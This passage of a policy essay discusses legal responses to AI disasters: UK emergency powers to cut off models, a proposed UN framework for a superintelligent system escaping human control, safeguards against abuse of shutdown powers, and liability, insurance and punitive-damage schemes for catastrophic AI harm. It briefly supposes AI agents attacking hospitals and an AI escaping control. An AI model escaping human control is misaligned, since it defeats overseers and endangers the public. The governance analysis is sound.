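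This objection holds only for some disasters. If an agent running on servers in another country attacks British hospitals, closing British data centers won't stop it. But if British hospitals have built a model into their own systems and it starts giving dangerous instructions, cutting off access to it within Britain would stop the harm, provided the hospitals can manage without it. A last-resort power could therefore be worth having even though it would do nothing in many of the worst scenarios.

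By October the government had said it would explore strengthening the bill against loss of control and study how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. On October 19 it tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, leaving the details to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that what seems to be the same clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. On paper, this would answer part of the objection about foreign models, but it would be difficult to enforce against a company with no staff or servers in Britain.

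On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This principle gives British officials no new authority. Emergency powers over AI could instead go in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general framework for crisis response, which the UK Government (2026) plans to review.

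### Truby's international plan

Jon Truby wants countries to agree in advance on a joint response that could start as soon as officials suspect AI involvement. Truby expects the first signs to look like an ordinary outage or security failure, with card payments failing and ambulances going to the wrong addresses. In the three-state example, a rule requiring proof of AI involvement could have delayed the response until most of the harm was done.

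A second TIME op-ed by Truby, summarized by the Centre for International Law at NUS, calls for a UN-backed framework in case a superintelligent AI system escapes human control. The framework would set out warning signs, triggers for declaring a crisis and measures for shutting systems down. A single authorized channel would handle communication and containment. Truby supports the proposal with existing principles of international law, such as the duty to prevent cross-border harm, and also considers who could legitimately negotiate with the AI system on humanity's behalf.

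Disaster law has no precedent for negotiating with a hazard, so it offers little help with that last question. But a single channel would also be useful in more ordinary emergencies. Without one, a government might order the shutdown of a model that another country was using to trace the fault. The idea has some support in China. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the experts who called on governments in September 2024 to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness.

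The difficult part is deciding who can invoke emergency powers. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency. Under a UN framework, the United States and China would both have to accept the answer, and the company responsible may well be based in one of them.

Chatham House suggests relying partly on existing institutions, because they can activate their own crisis protocols without waiting for states to agree. The Financial Stability Board could extend its arrangements to financial shocks involving AI, and the UN's technology office could write a protocol for incidents that cross borders. This looks easier to achieve than Truby's framework, but it would mostly speed up meetings and information sharing, and neither body can make a developer shut down a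 model.

### Continuity of government and the danger of abuse

Emergency powers can't be used if the officials who hold them are dead or unreachable. Many state constitutions have continuity-of-government clauses, mostly from the Cold War, that let the legislature fill vacant offices or move the capital after an attack. The Santa Clara article *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* discusses these clauses in the context of AI. Whether a clause covers an AI disaster depends largely on its wording, as with the Stafford Act. California's clause covers a "war-caused or enemy-caused disaster," which could include a foreign government's AI attack but apparently not a malfunction. In 2019, Washington State's voters widened their clause to cover catastrophic incidents as well as enemy attacks.

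A broad legal definition of disaster helps officials respond to a real emergency, but it also makes it easier for them to claim one. Frazier worries that with AI, officials will get used to invoking emergency powers before anything has happened. President Carter's use of a disaster statute to manage the arrival of refugees shows how much a broad definition can cover.

Governments can also extend powers beyond the case that first justified them, and drop safeguards when they do. British ministers can already restrict equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in 5G networks. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes an August 2026 proposal to extend similar powers to suppliers in energy, water, transport, health and data centers. The telecoms law requires ministers to publicly designate a supplier as a security risk before they act against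 it. The new proposal would not require this, and it would let ministers forbid a company that receives an order from discussing it. Ministers would still have to publish a notice naming that company, but they would not have to name the supplier.

Misusing a power to shut down AI models could do more harm than misusing the Stafford Act. When a President misuses the Act, the harm is mostly misdirected money. A minister who can shut down a model could cut off a service that millions of people use to find information or criticize the government.

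The court order in Anthropic's draft bill is the strongest of the proposed safeguards, because the government must convince someone outside the executive before it can act. Getting one takes time, though, and Shaffer Shane thinks the government may need companies to act within hours. Judges can sometimes rule that quickly. A reasonable compromise would be to let the government's order take effect at once but lapse after a few days unless a judge confirms it.

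A statutory threshold, such as the "catastrophic risk" in the MPs' amendment, gives judges a test to apply. It offers limited protection on its own, because the amendment includes risks to national security, a term governments tend to interpret broadly. Another safeguard is to involve two officials, as the Stafford Act does in most cases by requiring one elected official to request a declaration before another can make it. A shutdown power could similarly require a request from a technical agency and approval from a minister. That would protect against a minister acting on a whim, but not against a government whose agencies follow its orders.

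### When nobody is left to help

Most of these arrangements rely on help from outside the disaster area. Towns get help from neighboring towns and states from other states, which works for a hurricane because most of the country is unaffected.

The three-state failure would leave 47 states able to help. Suppose every state has 100 technicians who can restore hospital systems, and each affected state needs 300. The three states are then short of 600 technicians, and the others can cover this by lending about one in eight of theirs. If the same failure hits all fifty states, the country is short of 10,000 technicians and no state has any to spare.

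COVID-19 came close to this because every state faced the same disaster at once. The federal government could still borrow money to send to the states, but money could not quickly produce trained nurses or ventilators. An AI failure could spread even faster if hospitals and banks across the country depended on the same model. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident involving AI agents could be faster and more widespread than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

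In the United States, outside help may also become scarcer for political reasons. The Trump administration wants states to take on more of the disaster response, and in May 2026 a federal review council recommended major changes to FEMA's aid programs.

Truby's plan likewise assumes that some countries will still be functioning normally, since joint action helps most in that case. If a failure is global, hospitals will have to manage with what they already have. Paper forms, a stock of essential drugs and staff who have practiced working without computers would keep many hospitals open, and governments have to pay for these before the emergency.

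## Paying for AI disasters through liability, insurance and public funds

After a disaster, victims who want compensation from whoever caused it usually have to sue, and lawsuits work badly for disasters. Rabin's *Some Thoughts on Compensation and Remedial Relief for Disasters* considers how victims of the September 11 attacks would have fared without the fund that Congress created for them. The hijackers had no money. The airlines typically had $1.5 billion of liability insurance per plane, which thousands of successful claims would have used up quickly, probably bankrupting the companies. The claims might also have failed, because a court could have held that the terrorists caused the deaths, rather than any carelessness by the airlines. Passengers' families had a better case than the families of people who died in the buildings, so families who lost someone in the same crash could have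 received very different sums.

Suing the government is hard too. After Katrina, a federal court dismissed claims against the Army Corps of Engineers over the failed levees, because federal agencies are immune from suits over discretionary policy decisions.

Courts may also refuse to compensate losses that are only financial. When about 100,000 tons of natural gas leaked from a storage site near Porter Ranch, California, local businesses that had to close sued for their lost profits. The California Supreme Court ruled against them. Under the same rule, a shop that closed because an AI agent had disabled card payments would probably get nothing from the developer.

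If a terrorist used an AI model to design a virus, victims would face several of these problems at once. The terrorist would have no money, and the developer would argue that the terrorist's crime was the real cause.

Congress sometimes compensates disaster victims with public money. The September 11 fund paid between $250,000 and $7 million for each death, and claimants did not have to prove fault. But Congress created no similar fund after the Oklahoma City bombing or Hurricane Katrina, and Rabin thinks another is unlikely. Lawsuits work best when the defendant is rich and clearly responsible. For example, BP stayed in business after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which cost it about $65 billion.

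### When liability discourages prevention

Liability can also make disasters more likely. Farber argues that the law's distinction between action and inaction gives people a reason to postpone or skip prevention. The standard example is a prescribed burn, in which a landowner burns off dry brush so that a later wildfire has less fuel. Neighbors can sue if the burn escapes, but they have a much weaker case if the landowner does nothing and a wildfire later sweeps across the overgrown land, even though doing nothing may have harmed them more. Farber would limit liability for measures like prescribed burns and reject strict liability.

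Since 2021, California has required people who set prescribed burns to pay for fighting an escaped fire only if they were grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless. Ordinary negligence is still enough to make them liable for damage to a neighbor's property, according to UC ANR (2026), the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division. *Litigating Catastrophe* (Leach, 2022) finds that some kinds of wildfire litigation probably make society more fragile, while suits over sea-level rise probably make it less fragile.

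AI developers could face the same choice as the landowner. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous flaw in a model that hospitals rely on. If it shuts the model down, patients harmed by the outage will know whom to sue, but if it leaves the model running, there may never be a lawsuit.

Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal protection for researchers who look for flaws. This would be similar to Farber's protection for prescribed burns, because these researchers also take a legal risk. The experts in their RAND study rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards as the most promising measures. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions as the least promising, and thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years. The experts answered in January and February 2025, before California passed SB 53, so their views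 on what is politically feasible may be out of date.

### Wildfires in California

California has tried no-fault liability for disasters on a large scale. In other western states, people who lose a home to a power-line fire have to show that the utility was negligent. *Wildfire Liability in California*, Farber's primer for Legal Planet, explains that California makes utilities pay even when they were not negligent. The state constitution requires compensation when the government takes or damages private property. In a 1999 wildfire case, a court applied this rule to private utilities because they can take land for power lines and spread losses across the public by raising rates.

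In November 2018, equipment belonging to Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) started a fire that killed 85 people and destroyed more than 18,000 buildings, according to PBS. PG&E faced up to $30 billion in liabilities for this and other fires but was worth only about $12 billion, according to the magazine Resources. The no-fault rule had made it easier to establish that PG&E owed the money, but did not ensure that the company could pay. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 with 750 lawsuits against it and eventually agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement.

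The legislature could not repeal the rule, because it comes from the constitution. Instead, it created the Wildfire Fund in 2019, funded half by utilities and half by a charge on their customers. Farber criticizes courts for turning disaster liability into constitutional law, partly because legislatures then cannot repeal it.

The fund separates compensating victims from judging the utility's conduct, which a lawsuit normally does together. Victims get paid whether or not the utility was at fault. The utility covers the first $1 billion of claims, and the fund reimburses the rest. State regulators then decide whether the utility behaved as a reasonable utility would have. If it didn't, it must repay the fund some or all of the money. A utility with a state safety certificate starts with a presumption that it acted reasonably, which gives utilities a reason to earn one.

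The Eaton Fire alone may now empty the fund. It destroyed 9,400 structures outside Los Angeles and killed 19 people in January 2025. The leading theory is that transmission lines owned by Southern California Edison started it. Estimates of the insured losses run from $7 billion to almost $23 billion. By June 2026 the fund had received $14.7 billion of a planned $21 billion and had paid out $1.13 billion for two PG&E fires, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees the fund.

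In September 2025 the state closed the original fund to new fires and created a second account of up to $18 billion. That account holds no money until the fund's administrator activates it. A state study estimated that a fund with a 75 percent chance of lasting 20 years would need $36 billion.

Payment is also slow. PG&E's last settlements for an October 2019 fire were not due until 2026. Southern California Edison has tried to move faster with a voluntary program, which had offered Eaton Fire victims more than $750 million by July, according to Insurance Journal's *California Utility Has Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims* (2026). In late August, Governor Gavin Newsom announced a compromise with legislators to get money to survivors sooner, but said the fund still needed structural reform to last in the long term (California Governor's Office, 2026). Analysts quoted by S&P Global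 (2026) noted that the compromise did not add a way to replenish the fund.

### Strict liability for AI developers

Despite this record, several writers want strict liability for AI. Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in the magazine Noema that the law should treat developing frontier AI like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, where a person who causes harm pays for it even after taking every reasonable precaution.

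Weil's argument rests on a weakness in negligence law. A victim who sues for negligence has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts do not count "don't build the model" as one. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, the victim may have no precaution to name, in which case the developer wins even though it chose to create the risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) adds that victims can't see the training and safety decisions they would need to prove negligence. This July 2026 summary of the Institute's model bill sets out the main terms:

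- Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations are strictly liable for catastrophic harm.
- Harm is catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Victims can count the harm from one event or add it up over any 12 months.
- A developer that publishes a model's weights remains liable for foreseeable harm for five years, including harm from versions that others have modified.
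- Businesses that merely use a model are exempt, and a developer cannot shift its liability to them by contract.

The 12-month count avoids the problem with SB 53's single-incident rule, but the thresholds create an odd cutoff. If a model kills 99 people and does no other serious damage, their families have to prove fault, but a 100th death removes that burden for everyone.

Farber's case against strict liability concerns disasters in general, so the disagreement with Weil and the Institute depends partly on how similar an AI developer is to a power company. A utility can maintain its lines and cut the power on windy days, but the damage from a fire also depends on how many people live in dry hills and what they build there. Resources criticizes California's rule for doing little to encourage homeowners and communities to reduce the risk. An AI developer decides how to train, test and release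 its model, while someone who catches an engineered virus could have done almost nothing to prevent it. Strict liability therefore makes more sense for AI developers than for utilities. It makes less sense when a hospital runs everything on one model without a backup, because the hospital could have prevented much of the harm cheaply. The Institute's bill leaves negligence law in place, so a careless hospital might still have to pay something.

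The two sides also differ on how liability would affect precautions. Under negligence law, a test that reveals a danger is strong evidence that the developer knew about it, which gives the developer a reason not to run the test. A strictly liable developer pays for harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so testing can only help it avoid liability. But strict liability does not protect a developer when a precaution, such as an emergency shutdown, itself causes harm. A statute could make developers strictly liable for harm a model does, but liable for harm from testing it or turning it off only if they were grossly negligent. That would keep Farber's protection for prevention while still compensating the victims of AI disasters. Legislators could also amend the statute if it worked badly, which California could not do with its wildfire rule.

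None of this makes developers able to pay. Among the key provisions that the Institute lists, none requires them to carry insurance.

### A pool like the nuclear industry's

The nuclear industry has a partial solution. In the 1950s, American companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could cost more than any of them owned, and insurers would not cover it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators strictly liable, meaning victims don't have to prove negligence, but capped what operators could owe. By Rabin's figures, each operator must buy $450 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to $131 million plus a 5 percent surcharge. With nearly 100 reactors, that makes about $13 billion available. Victims still have to prove that the accident caused their injuries.

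Trout's proposal for AI, mentioned earlier, builds on this model, and Tran notes that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for compulsory nuclear-style insurance in November 2025. Suppose five AI developers joined a pool on the same terms. The first layer would be the insurance of the developer that caused the disaster, and all five would then contribute:

$450 million + 5 × $131 million × 1.05 ≈ $1.14 billion

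The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since raised the two amounts to $500 million and about $158 million, which brings the total to roughly $1.33 billion. This is just above SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property losses, so the pool could pay for little more than the smallest loss that the statute treats as catastrophic. The insured losses from the Eaton Fire alone were 5 to 17 times as large.

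The nuclear pool is bigger because it has so many members. Five AI developers could match its $13 billion only if each contributed about $2.5 billion. Google could afford that, but a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for New York's RAISE Act, could not. Contributions could instead rise with the danger of a company's models. Weil similarly suggests requiring developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities.

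Developers in a pool have a reason to watch their rivals, since they will help pay for each other's accidents. But a cap on liability weakens the incentive to prevent the largest disasters. A developer that owes the same amount for a $2 billion disaster as for a $200 billion one saves no more by preventing the larger one.

### Victims in other countries

Many victims of an AI disaster may live outside the developer's country. Tran compares schemes that have dealt with this problem in other fields. In Europe, the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million of national money and €300 million contributed jointly by the member states. It directs all claims to the reactor's operator, so victims know whom to claim against. Germany and Austria objected during the drafting that this would let other negligent parties escape liability.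 Choosing one party to receive all claims is also harder with AI. If a Southeast Asian startup built a medical chatbot on an American company's free model, the startup would be easier to sue but less able to pay.

International schemes also have gaps between them. Until the late 1980s, the Paris Convention was not linked to a second nuclear treaty, the Vienna Convention, so an accident in a member country of one did not automatically create liability for damage in a member country of the other. An AI scheme without either the United States or China would have a larger gap.

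During COVID-19, the World Health Organization and its partners ran no-fault compensation programs for people injured by vaccines, including in war zones and countries with weak courts. These programs are the best precedent for compensating poor victims quickly, but a weak one for deciding who should pay. Governments wanted manufacturers to release vaccines fast, and the programs removed a reason to hesitate, whereas most advocates of AI liability want developers to hesitate more. Tran objects that public compensation for AI harm could leave the profits private while taxpayers cover the losses, and finds few scholars who want the state to pay for everything. A developer-financed fund would avoid most of this problem, though countries would still have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. Tran does not propose a particular institution, because rivalry between the major powers makes agreement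 unlikely.

### Harms too large to compensate

Liability can't work if an AI system kills everyone, because nobody will be left to sue, but it also fails in much smaller disasters. Weil gives the example of a system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the damage gets worse.

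Weil's answer is to charge developers for these risks earlier, through punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, the court would also charge for the much larger disaster that the same conduct risked. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

punitive damages = expected harm from the uninsurable disaster ÷ chance of the smaller incident

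Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that does $50 million of damage. If the smaller accident happens, the developer pays $50 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages, which is the $10 million expected harm divided by 0.01. Before releasing the model, the developer therefore faces expected punitive damages of $10 million, equal to the expected harm from the disaster, and has a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the risk.

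The punitive damages depend heavily on a probability that nobody can measure, and two honest experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of 100. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million, the damages rise to $100 billion, which might itself bankrupt the developer.

Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a large disaster less likely. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. This helps, but the court must then make a second difficult estimate. Weil accepts that the method also does little if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

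Present law does not allow most of this. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and courts have never based them on harm that did not happen. Judges could change these rules, but Weil thinks legislation is more likely to succeed. A statute could also set the rule before the first accident and require developers to buy insurance before they train or release a model. A company that underestimates the danger would then have to convince an insurer that the danger is low. But an insurer will not pay claims after human extinction either, so its premium would reflect that risk only if the policy also covered punitive damages for smaller accidents.
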